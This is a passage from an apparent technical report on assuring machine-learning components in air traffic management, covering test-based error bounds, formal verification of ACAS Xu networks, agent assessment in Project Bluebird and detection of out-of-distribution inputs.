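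The authority could approve a provider's retraining procedure in advance, with fixed inputs, a fixed ODD, a fresh test set and limits on how far predictions may move for each aircraft type. Versions within those limits would need only a short report. US medical-device regulators already approve plans of this kind for AI products. A new input, a wider ODD or a new use of the output would still require a full assessment. So would a change to the monitor or its thresholds, because the safety argument for every later version would depend on them.

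## What testing and proof can show within the intended operating conditions

All four approaches depend on what testing and proof can establish about a model within its operational design domain (ODD). A provider that puts a monitor around a learned component still has to know how often the component fails, and one that relies on human review has to know how often the tool makes errors that reviewers must catch. EASA and the FAA both want evidence of the model's own expected error. Testing can estimate an error rate with a stated level of confidence. Mathematical proof can rule out an error completely, but so far mostly for small networks and narrow questions.

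### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each use, and the uses are independent. The probability of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for small $p$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$. The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. If failures occur at a rate $\lambda$, the probability of $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. The table applies this to a centre with 30 sectors open day and night.

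| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time at the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 114 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 11,400 years |

One failure during the test raises the second requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. If the developers respond by retraining the model, strictly speaking the count of test hours restarts at zero, because the retrained model is a new one.

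The same arithmetic applies to hand-written software, which is why aviation doesn't rely on testing alone for its most critical functions. With a neural network, reviewers can't compensate for the limits of testing by reading the code, so the tests matter more.

Many tools in air traffic management have much looser limits than those in the bottom rows of the table. The hypothetical climb predictor is allowed to be wrong by more than 1,000 feet per minute in up to one climb in 500. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the centre needs 1,500 climbs without such an error, which it could record in a few days. The predictor would also pass with 10 such errors in 10,000 climbs, because the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be about one in 590. Testing can therefore support the use of a tool whose errors other people and systems usually catch, but not a claim that a component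 alone will cause an accident less than once in a billion hours.

### Average error and Hoeffding's inequality

Some requirements concern an average, such as the share of predictions that are wrong or the mean error in seconds. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for any measure of error that lies between 0 and 1. If $\hat R$ is the average error on $n$ independent test cases and $R$ is the true average, then

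$$P\big(R > \hat R + \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for the margin $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If 3% of an arrival predictor's test results are wrong, its true error rate is below 4.2% with 95% confidence. The inequality requires no information about the model, so it applies equally to a straight line and to a network with a billion parameters. Errors measured in seconds must be capped before the inequality can be used. If the centre counts every error above ten minutes as ten minutes, the same test gives a margin of about seven seconds on the average error.

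The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.5 million cases. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose limit when failures are rare. For 10,000 cases without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, while the $3/n$ rule gives 0.03%. A provider should choose the calculation before testing, based on the requirement it must meet.

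Setting a separate requirement for each aircraft type means collecting far more data. If the climb requirement has to hold for each of the 60 types in the ODD, the centre needs 1,500 clean climbs per type, or 90,000 in all, and collecting enough for the rarest types may take years.

### When test cases are not independent

These formulas all assume independent test cases. Splitting the data by whole days keeps the training data out of the test set, but the flights within each test day still share the same wind, runway and controllers.

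A common correction divides the number of cases by a factor that depends on the group size $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same group:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 10,000 test flights come from 100 days with 100 flights each, and the correlation between flights on the same day is only 0.1. The effective number of flights is then about 917, and the margin grows from 1.2 to roughly 4 percentage points. A more cautious method is to treat each day's average as a single case, which avoids estimating the correlation but gives a margin of 12 points with 100 cases. Neither calculation helps much if one weather pattern lasted for most of the test.

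Correlation distorts the table of failure-free hours even more. If 30 sectors use the same weather feed, 300,000 sector-hours provide only 10,000 hours of evidence about failures caused by a stale feed, because the sectors aren't separate trials. The upper limit on the rate of these failures is then about one in 3,300 hours instead of one in 100,000.

### Why bounds based on model size are too loose

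Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model that the developers chose without looking at the test data. It doesn't hold for the error on the training data, because training picks the parameters that fit those data best. Many generalisation bounds deal with this by allowing for every model that training could have picked. If there are $K$ of them, the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

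This adds little to the margin when $K$ is small. A team that uses 10,000 validation flights to choose among 100 finished models has a margin of 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.2. But a network with $d$ parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32d}$ possible settings, so $\ln K$ is about $22d$. With 13,000 parameters, a margin of one percentage point requires 1.4 billion training examples. With 310 million parameters and 5,500 examples, the margin is about 790, or 79,000 percentage points. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound is true but useless, and researchers call it *vacuous*.

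More refined bounds replace the count with something smaller, such as the size of the weights or how much the model changes when one training example changes. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the research project on EASA's learning assurance objectives, examined 13 bounds. The consortium consists of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. It applied several bounds to three aviation models. McAllester's bound, which depends on how far training moved the model from an initial guess, gave these limits after training:

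- 0.06 for a collision avoidance network with about 13,000 parameters and a huge amount of training data;
- 15 for a network with about 7 million parameters that finds damage in photographs of aircraft;
- 90 for a speech recogniser with about 310 million parameters.

Only the first is informative, and even there a low average error doesn't guarantee the right advisory. The collision avoidance network estimates a cost for each possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest cost. As the consortium points out, two costs may differ by only 1%, so a small error in either can change the advisory.

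Shrinking a model can tighten a bound on the gap between its training error and its true error. In a test on pictures of clothing, the consortium cut a network from about 8.3 million parameters to 425,000. One such bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while measured accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. The improved guarantee is still weak, because it corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 37%, far below what the network achieved in the test.

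Under EASA's objectives, applicants quantify generalisation before training and then verify that the result on the test data stays within the bound. With a bound of 90, almost any recogniser would pass. A large, fresh test set and Hoeffding's inequality are more useful to a provider, since the bound they give doesn't depend on the size of the model. Complexity bounds are more useful to developers comparing designs than to an authority deciding whether to approve one.

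### MLEAP's air traffic speech recogniser

The consortium's speech recognition case shows how a good test result can depend on where the recordings came from. Airbus wanted a recogniser for exchanges between pilots and controllers that would work in real time whatever the speaker's accent. The target was a word error rate of at most 10%:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words deleted} + \text{words inserted}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

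Airbus had five hours of recordings from French airports. The MLEAP Consortium tested its recogniser on those and on ATCO2, a public collection of about an hour with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents. It also tested two larger public models, before and after further training on the Airbus recordings.

| Recogniser | Error on Airbus recordings | Error on ATCO2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
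| Airbus's own | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Public model A | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Public model A, after further training | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| Public model B | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Public model B, after further training | 14.76% | 29.85% |

Airbus's recogniser came close to the target on Airbus's own recordings but got almost everything wrong on the ATCO2 recordings. The consortium attributes this to differences in recording equipment, accents, and the names of airports, waypoints and airlines. It had set aside a tenth of the Airbus recordings, about 680, for testing. If those were independent and each recording's error were capped at 100%, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true average error below about 16%. That limit would apply to French airports but not to ATCO2. Airbus wanted the system to handle any accent, so the ATCO2 speakers were within the intended conditions even though the test data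 didn't represent them.

Better models have surely appeared since then, so the error rates are dated. The difference between the columns matters more for approval. A provider can learn little from a supplier's figure for another country until it repeats the test with its own radios, controllers and place names.

Word error rate is also a poor measure of risk. "Speedbird four two descend flight level two eight zero" has nine words. If the recogniser gets only the "eight" wrong, the error rate is 11%, close to the target, but the flight data contain the wrong level. At a 10% error rate with independent mistakes, all three digits of a level would be right only 73% of the time. A safety requirement should therefore count wrong levels, headings and callsigns separately. Airbus included identifying callsigns among its system objectives but trained the model to minimise errors over all words alike.

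The project had trouble showing that a dataset is complete. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drew on more than 80 references, and tried both academic methods and commercial tools. The project's executive summary, *MLEAP* by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports that no method it tried could measure even a few of these factors separately. The experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. A provider can count accents, microphones and callsigns, but no accepted calculation turns those counts into proof of coverage.

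Artificial data can fill gaps, but too much of it can increase the error. In the clothing test, the consortium added slightly rotated and shifted copies to 60,000 original pictures. The error fell until the set reached about 100,000 pictures, then rose as the copies came to outnumber the originals, because the training data no longer resembled the test data. A provider that adds simulated thunderstorms to its traffic recordings should use data from real flights to check for the same effect.

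Galibert and colleagues compare three families of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical tests suit most properties but can sample only a tiny part of a large input space. Formal methods can prove that a model stays stable, usually in a small region around one input. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, so the authors suggest them for less critical uses. They recommend combining methods. EASA said in its concept paper that it would use the results to complete its suggested means of compliance.

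### Predicting go-arounds

Some events, such as go-arounds, are too rare for ordinary accuracy figures to be very informative. In a go-around, a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, usually along a published route. If the controller has just cleared a departure on a conflicting route, the two aircraft may end up too close. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes SafeOPS, a European research project on a tool that would warn controllers when an approaching aircraft is likely to go around. The controller could then hold the departure or prepare a different instruction.

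Beller and colleagues give the average rate in Europe as 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches. A program that never predicts one would therefore be right 99.7% of the time, but useless. Over 100,000 approaches, a tool that catches 80% of go-arounds and wrongly flags 1% of normal landings would catch 240 of the 300 go-arounds and raise 997 false warnings. Its accuracy would be 98.9%, lower than the useless program's, and only about one warning in five would be correct. The tool may still be worth having if acting on a warning causes little disruption, such as a one-minute delay to a departure. At a busy airport, though, 997 such delays could use up more capacity than the tool saves.

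The test set also has to be very large because go-arounds are rare. Ten thousand approaches contain about 30. If the tool catches 24 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 61% to 92%. An airport with 250,000 arrivals a year would supply about 750 go-arounds, enough for a good overall estimate. But most go-arounds cause no difficulty, because traffic is light or the routes don't conflict. If one in 20 is dangerous, the airport would supply fewer than 40 test cases a year of the kind that justifies the tool.

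Data from several airports would help, although local procedures and terrain affect both the causes and the consequences of a go-around. A prediction made two nautical miles from the runway leaves a controller about 50 seconds if the aircraft is flying at 140 knots. A prediction at eight miles would leave more time, but the crew may not yet have met the wind shift or occupied runway that makes them go around. A requirement for such a tool should therefore state the detection rate and false warning rate together with the time remaining.

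### Testing agents as if they were trainees

It isn't obvious what to measure when a system gives instructions itself. Keeping aircraft five miles apart is necessary, but a controller can do that and still work dangerously. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, uses the existing standard for human controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026) adapted the assessment at the end of NATS's five-month basic course for new area controllers.

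The agents work in a simulated sector called Medway. Developers can practise on about 30 exercises, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for students. Each agent controls three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches and writes a report. A separate assessor uses the reports to grade four competencies. The assessment does not cover radio phraseology or human factors, and the agents send instructions through software instead of speaking.

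| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A candidate must be satisfactory in everything, so neither agent passed. Falcon never let two aircraft lose separation, yet the assessor failed it on safety. NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that stay safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or nobody gives another instruction. The assessor found that Falcon hadn't done this in several situations, and that Hawk had given one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times.

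The detailed reports are the method's main strength. Three runs without a loss of separation total 1.5 hours, which by the $3/T$ rule is consistent with up to two losses an hour. An instructor who sees an agent rely on luck learns far more from the same runs. To check that instructors agreed, the project had at least seven of them grade each of 19 scenarios, with a mix of human trainees and agents. One common measure of agreement came to 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement. Instructors graded agents as consistently as they graded people.

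The simulator also had to reproduce the original exercises. The team replayed trainees' instructions and compared the resulting flight paths with those from the college simulator. In each exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft differed by more than 2.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet in height. Staff checked these aircraft by hand to make sure that every planned conflict remained and no new ones had arisen.

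Hawk improved after its developers read the first reports and changed its logic. For example, the number of aircraft that missed their agreed exit levels fell from three in January to none in August. If the second round used the same three exercises, some of this improvement may be specific to them. EASA warns about this problem when developers tune a model against its test set. A regulator would want new exercises for each attempt.

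Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned component. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for good flight paths. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the project has built five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but has put only these two through the formal assessment.

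Examiners can infer a lot from three good runs by a person, because they know that the student faces more training before working alone and that people who understand one crossing conflict usually understand a slightly different one. But a neural network might handle the three exercises perfectly and fail when one aircraft starts two miles further west. The trainee assessment is therefore a good minimum standard for a learned agent, best used alongside thousands of automatically varied runs. Carvell and colleagues plan an open training sector with automatically generated scenarios, which would make such runs easier.

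### What the ACAS Xu networks replace

Proof avoids the sampling problem by covering every input in a region at once. Researchers developed much of the method on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. It is an airborne system, but it has become the standard example because it is small and has an exact specification.

Its designers computed the best advisory for each combination of distance, angles, speeds, time and previous advisory, and stored the results in a table. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The table takes up more than two gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table.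 *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes how 45 small networks replaced the table and took up 2.4 megabytes, less than 1/800 of the table's size.

The networks produce an output for every possible state, including those between the table's entries. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of those had failed, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below two per million encounters of the kind simulated. *Reluplex* (2017) argues that such testing can't prove that a continuous network is free of faulty behaviour.

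### What Reluplex proved, and how

*Reluplex* introduced a solver of the same name and applied it to ten properties of the networks. One property is that a network must not prefer the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The solver searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property is proved for the whole region. The solver proved this property for the networks that the researchers checked.

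The search is difficult because each of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network can be either zero or active, which allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations. For any one combination, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard solver can handle.

A network with two units shows the choice that a verifier faces:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A quick method tracks only the range of each unit. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ might be as high as 2, and the method cannot prove the property. An exact method splits the problem at $x = 1$. Below that point the second unit is zero, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. Above it, $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. This proves the property, but it requires checking two cases.

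Reluplex delays this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, by temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then corrects these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when corrections keep failing. In practice, this avoids most of the combinations, though some of the original problems took days and others never finished.

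### What verifiers manage now

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included 186 ACAS Xu problems, based on the same ten properties, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Many current tools start with a quick range calculation and split only the cases it does not resolve.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which none could both give a definite answer to every question and scale to large problems. Quick methods may fail to prove a true property, while exact methods may run out of time. For a speech recogniser with 310 million parameters, a realistic proof might cover small changes to one recording, but it wouldn't show that the recogniser transcribes Czech-accented English correctly.

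*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes a simpler approach for models with few inputs, which is to round each input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them if the number is small enough. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion cases, which is feasible, but ten inputs give $10^{20}$, which is too many. Rounding loses some information, though the method kept acceptable accuracy for ACAS Xu. A climb predictor with five or six inputs might suit this approach, but a model that takes in a whole sector's traffic wouldn't.

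### Keeping the table where the proof fails

If a trusted table exists, developers can keep the parts of it that the network gets wrong. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, call this a *safety net*. They describe an earlier version for ACAS Xu that worked as follows:

1. Its developers divided the possible states into 304,000 boxes.
2. For each box, a fast verifier tried to prove that the network could give only advisories consistent with the table. Reluplex and another exact solver took the boxes that it couldn't decide.
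3. Where no proof succeeded, the developers stored the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and uses the network only if there isn't one.

The network agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. The stored part of the table took up only 162 kilobytes in one design and 39 kilobytes in another, but the networks were much larger, at 122 and 218 megabytes. The proofs also covered only part of the problem, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before loss of vertical separation.

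Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared each network with its table at every grid point and stored the table's entry wherever the two disagreed. Their best networks matched the table at 97% or more of the points. Each network and its stored entries together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. A less accurate network would have been just as safe, but more of the table would have had to be stored.

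Their guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas the earlier version's boxes also covered the states between them, where real aircraft nearly always are. The full ACAS X tables can also be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study.

Few ground systems could use this design directly. A control centre can buy enough memory for a two-gigabyte table, so a centre with a trusted table would have little reason to replace it with a network. A trajectory predictor has no such table, since nobody knows the correct answer until the flight is over. The method is more promising where a network replaces a trusted but slow algorithm. A centre could run such a sequencing algorithm overnight on a grid of possible traffic situations, compare its answers with the network's and store the cases where they differ.

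### ForMuLA and proofs without a table

In their ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance, 2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a component with no complete specification, a neural network that estimates the remaining service life of a mechanical bearing. They wrote down properties that any sensible estimate should have and used verifiers to check them. These included stability under small changes in the sensor readings and monotonicity, which means that the estimated life shouldn't go up if the signs of damage increase and everything else stays the same.

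The climb predictor could have similar requirements. Let $x$ and $x'$ describe two flights that differ only in temperature, with $x'$ warmer. Since aircraft climb less well in hot air, the engineers could require

$$f(x') \le f(x)$$

for every such pair in the ODD. A verifier can check this by analysing two copies of the network together. A counterexample would give the engineers an exact flight to investigate, which is more useful than a poor average. But a predictor that returned 1,500 feet per minute for every flight would satisfy the property perfectly, so the centre would still need the accuracy tests.

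The MLEAP Consortium reports that its experiments confirmed and extended ForMuLA's findings on formal methods. Both projects used formal methods to support particular learning assurance objectives, mainly stability and robustness, and neither proves that a whole component is safe.

### From a proved network to a safe system

A proof about inputs and outputs assumes the inputs are correct. Suppose a learned conflict-resolution adviser has been proven to always turn an aircraft away from traffic straight ahead. If radar places the other aircraft a mile to the left of its true position, the adviser may give advice that is correct only for the reported position. The property being proved may also be wrong. The ACAS Xu table came from a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, so a network that matches the table exactly will reproduce any mistake in that model.

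Other problems arise after the output. The controller may read the instruction out too late, or reject it because of a thunderstorm that the adviser has no input for, and the pilot may mishear it. Analysts using the assessment method of Lanzi and colleagues list variations such as sensor errors, transmission delays and differences in reaction time, then build scenarios in which these combine to cause harm. Most of those variations lie outside the network, so a proof about the network alone can't cover them.

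The adviser's outputs also affect its later inputs. A left turn may be correct at one moment and a right turn correct ten seconds later, but an aircraft that alternates between them may get no farther from the other aircraft. *Closed-loop* verification accounts for this by including the aircraft's movement. At each step, it calculates every position the aircraft could have reached, gives those positions to the network, and works out where the resulting advisories could lead. Researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance properties for the simplified collision avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues used.

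These calculations have to overestimate the set of possible positions slightly to be sure of including them all. The excess can grow at each step until the set contains collisions that could never happen, and the proof fails even though the system is safe. The collision avoidance examples involve one pair of aircraft and a few variables. A sector with 12 aircraft needs at least 60 variables for position, height, speed and heading, and more to model the pilots and the controller. Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop proof for a learned adviser in a sector of that size.

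## Behaviour outside the training distribution

Test results apply to traffic that resembles the test data. Suppose an arrival predictor is wrong on 3% of its test flights, and a share $\alpha$ of next year's flights are of a kind that appears in neither the training data nor the test data. Its error rate in service will be

$$R_{\text{service}} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{tested}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

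The tests measure $R_{\text{tested}}$ but provide no information about $R_{\text{unseen}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If $\alpha$ is 2%, the overall rate will be between 2.94% and 4.94%. A flow manager could probably accept that as an average, but the predictor might be wrong about every unseen flight, and these flights tend to arrive together because the same storm or closure makes them all unusual.

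### Three ways in which traffic can differ from the training data

Inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) are the easiest to deal with. If the climb predictor's ODD ends at 41,000 feet, a line of conventional code can reject a flight at 43,000 feet. This check works only for conditions the system measures.

An input can also be inside every ODD limit but combine conditions in a way that doesn't occur in the training data. Suppose 20 uncommon conditions, such as a rare aircraft type or a strong crosswind, each affect 5% of arrivals independently. Two years of data from an airport with 250,000 arrivals a year would contain about three examples of any given set of four conditions. For a given set of five, the expected number is 0.16, so about 13,000 of the 15,504 possible sets would never appear. Each set is extremely rare, but an arrival with five or more of the conditions would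 occur nearly twice a day.

In practice, some of these conditions occur together and others exclude each other. A model may also handle a new combination well if the effects add up. If heat lowers a climb rate by 200 feet per minute and a heavy fuel load lowers it by 400, a model that has learned both effects might reasonably predict a combined reduction of 600. If the true reduction is 900, nothing in the training data would reveal the error. *AutoODD* (2025) similarly warns that when aircraft use machine learning to detect and avoid other traffic, hidden failures may appear only in particular combinations of weather, lighting and background.

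Gradual change may involve no unusual flights. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 2% of flights by older aircraft types and 10% of flights by a newer type. As airlines renew their fleets, the newer type's share of flights grows from 5% to 30%, and the overall error rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%. Every flight resembles some of the training data, so a detector that examines flights one at a time would miss the change.

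In this last kind of change, called *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input does not. The provider can calculate the new error rate from the old tests if they include enough flights of each type. In *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, so the old tests become misleading. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also describes *semantic shift*, in which the content is new, such as a type of object missing from the training images.

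Recent events in aviation have involved several of these changes at once.

| Event | What changed for a learned component | What a check of ODD ranges could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic collapse of spring 2020 | European traffic in April was nearly 90% below the previous April, and queues mostly disappeared | Each remaining flight could look ordinary |
| Airspace closures from February 2022 | Flights between Europe and East Asia moved to longer routes, adding traffic to other sectors | New flows made up of familiar aircraft at familiar levels |
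| Satellite navigation interference, including in the Baltic and eastern Mediterranean | Some aircraft lost their satellite position or broadcast a false one | A false position that moves at a believable speed |

The 2022 closures of Russian airspace show how concept shift can arise. A flight from Helsinki to Tokyo took about nine and a half hours over Russia before the closures and about 13 hours afterwards. The aircraft needed much more fuel and could therefore be heavier at departure. The climb predictor has no weight input, so the same aircraft type, departure airport and destination could now correspond to a slower climb. Controllers would see a series of climbs slower than predicted, although no input was out of range.

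### Why nobody can test for correct behaviour in advance

A provider can test its predictor on recordings from spring 2020, and probably should, but the results apply only to that kind of disruption. If the developers add the recordings to the training data, the data still won't cover the next unforeseen disruption. The statistical methods used inside the operational design domain (ODD) need test cases drawn from the same distribution as the cases in service, so they don't work for unforeseen events, which nobody can sample in advance.

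Simulation helps with events that people can imagine. A centre can simulate a closed sector or false aircraft positions and see what the model does. But the centre can't turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often such events will happen and how closely the simulator resembles them.

Formal proofs can cover inputs unlike any in the training data, because a network gives an output for every possible input. A verifier might prove that a small climb predictor never returns more than 6,000 feet per minute anywhere in the operational design domain, including for unseen combinations of inputs. This would rule out absurdly high predictions, but it wouldn't show that a prediction of 2,000 feet per minute is right, because that requires a reference answer, which a trajectory predictor doesn't have.

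The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the system can do this, it can reject the model's output and use a simpler method, and nobody has to establish how good that output would have been.

### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA's concept paper covers out-of-distribution inputs in its requirements and robustness tests, and sets objectives for monitoring in service. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main monitoring objectives. Under EXP-05, the system should check the model's inputs against the operational design domain in both range and distribution. EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern the model's outputs, including whether confidence stays at the specified level. Several human factors objectives concern the system's representation of the situation.

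EASA's concept paper does not make supervision of the operating conditions mandatory in air traffic management, because it isn't binding. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Torens and Gupta therefore go too far when they describe this supervision as mandatory under certification guidance.

The objectives leave the hardest choices to the applicant. A program can check whether a value is within a range, but a single flight doesn't have a distribution, so the applicant must decide how to measure whether it is typical. EASA doesn't prescribe a detector, a minimum detection rate or a maximum rate of false alarms. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for, but the paper gives no standard for judging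 the answers.

The FAA's roadmap does not require detection of out-of-distribution inputs and leaves unplanned conditions to in-service safety monitoring. The FAA concedes that a conventional failure analysis may not work, because the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be "identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensively stress testing the component, then testing the system and the aircraft.

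The FAA's research list includes several of the open questions. One project is to investigate whether a designer can describe the operating environment well enough to set adequate requirements and constraints. Another was to collect types of unexpected behaviour by the end of 2025, so that designers could allow for them. In response to the draft standard ED-324, the agency also asked for evidence of behaviour outside the ODD, which goes beyond detection. An applicant would have no obvious way to supply that evidence for an unforeseen condition.

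### How detectors score an unusual input

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many were designed for classifiers, which choose among fixed categories. A runway camera monitor, for example, might produce one number, or *logit*, for "runway occupied" and another for "runway clear". The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

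$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector rejects an input if the highest softmax probability is too low. With two categories, logits of 10 and 6 give the first a probability of 98.2%. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the input fits neither category. Far from the training data, many networks are almost linear, so a more extreme input can widen the gap between the logits. Widening it from 4 to 8 raises the confidence to 99.97%, even though the input may be much less like the training data.

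**Energy scores.** Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and −2 also give 98.2%. The energy score includes their overall size:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −10.02 for the first pair and −2.02 for the second. Familiar inputs usually have lower energy, so the detector would rate the second picture as more likely to be unfamiliar. Neither method applies directly to the climb predictor, which outputs a rate rather than a category.

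**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, allowing for how the quantities normally vary together. If $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records those variations, the distance is

$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Take an aircraft's ground speed and tailwind, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. For values $u$ and $v$, the formula becomes

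$$D_M = \sqrt{\frac{u^2 - 1.8\,uv + v^2}{0.19}}$$

A fast aircraft with a strong tailwind, at $u = 2$ and $v = 2$, has a distance of 2.05. An aircraft with the same ground speed but a strong headwind, at $u = 2$ and $v = -2$, has a distance of 8.94. If the data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, only 5% of ordinary flights have a distance above 2.45. A threshold at that value would accept the first aircraft and reject the second, even though $u$ and $v$ are each within their usual ranges for both aircraft. This check is useful in a control centre because a false satellite position could produce the second combination.

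Engineers often apply the distance formula to the network's internal values rather than its raw inputs. The formula assumes that the data form one cluster. If half of an airport's arrivals come from the east and half from the west, the average position may be somewhere no arrival flies. An aircraft there would have a distance near zero and look normal.

Density models estimate how common each region of the input space is, so they can represent two clusters with a gap between them. They work well with few input variables and enough data, but images and audio are harder to model. In 2018, researchers trained several density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind they were trained on.

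A team can train an ensemble of several models with different starting values and compare their predictions. If five models predict climb rates between 1,480 and 1,530 feet per minute, the flight probably resembles the training data. If the predictions range from 900 to 2,100, the training data do not determine the answer. This method suits models that predict quantities, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. For example, all five would predict the old climb rate for the heavier flight from Helsinki to Tokyo.

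### Why most alarms are false when unusual inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. This sounds accurate, but if only one input in 1,000 is OOD, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%$$

A centre with 5,000 flights a day would get about 255 alarms, of which fewer than five would be correct. These numbers depend heavily on the false alarm rate and on how common out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are. The table shows how they vary for a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs in every case.

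| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct alarms at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |

The bottom row might describe a day of widespread navigation interference. The detector is quite reliable on such a day, although it is nearly useless for finding one odd flight on a normal day. A centre could therefore alert its supervisor when the hourly number of alarms jumps, and simply log individual alarms.

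The harm from false alarms depends on what they trigger. If the system uses the old climb predictor for each flight the detector rejects, without alerting the controller, 250 false alarms do little harm, since they make predictions somewhat less accurate for 5% of flights. If each alarm appears on a controller's screen, controllers will soon ignore the alarms, including the few that are right.

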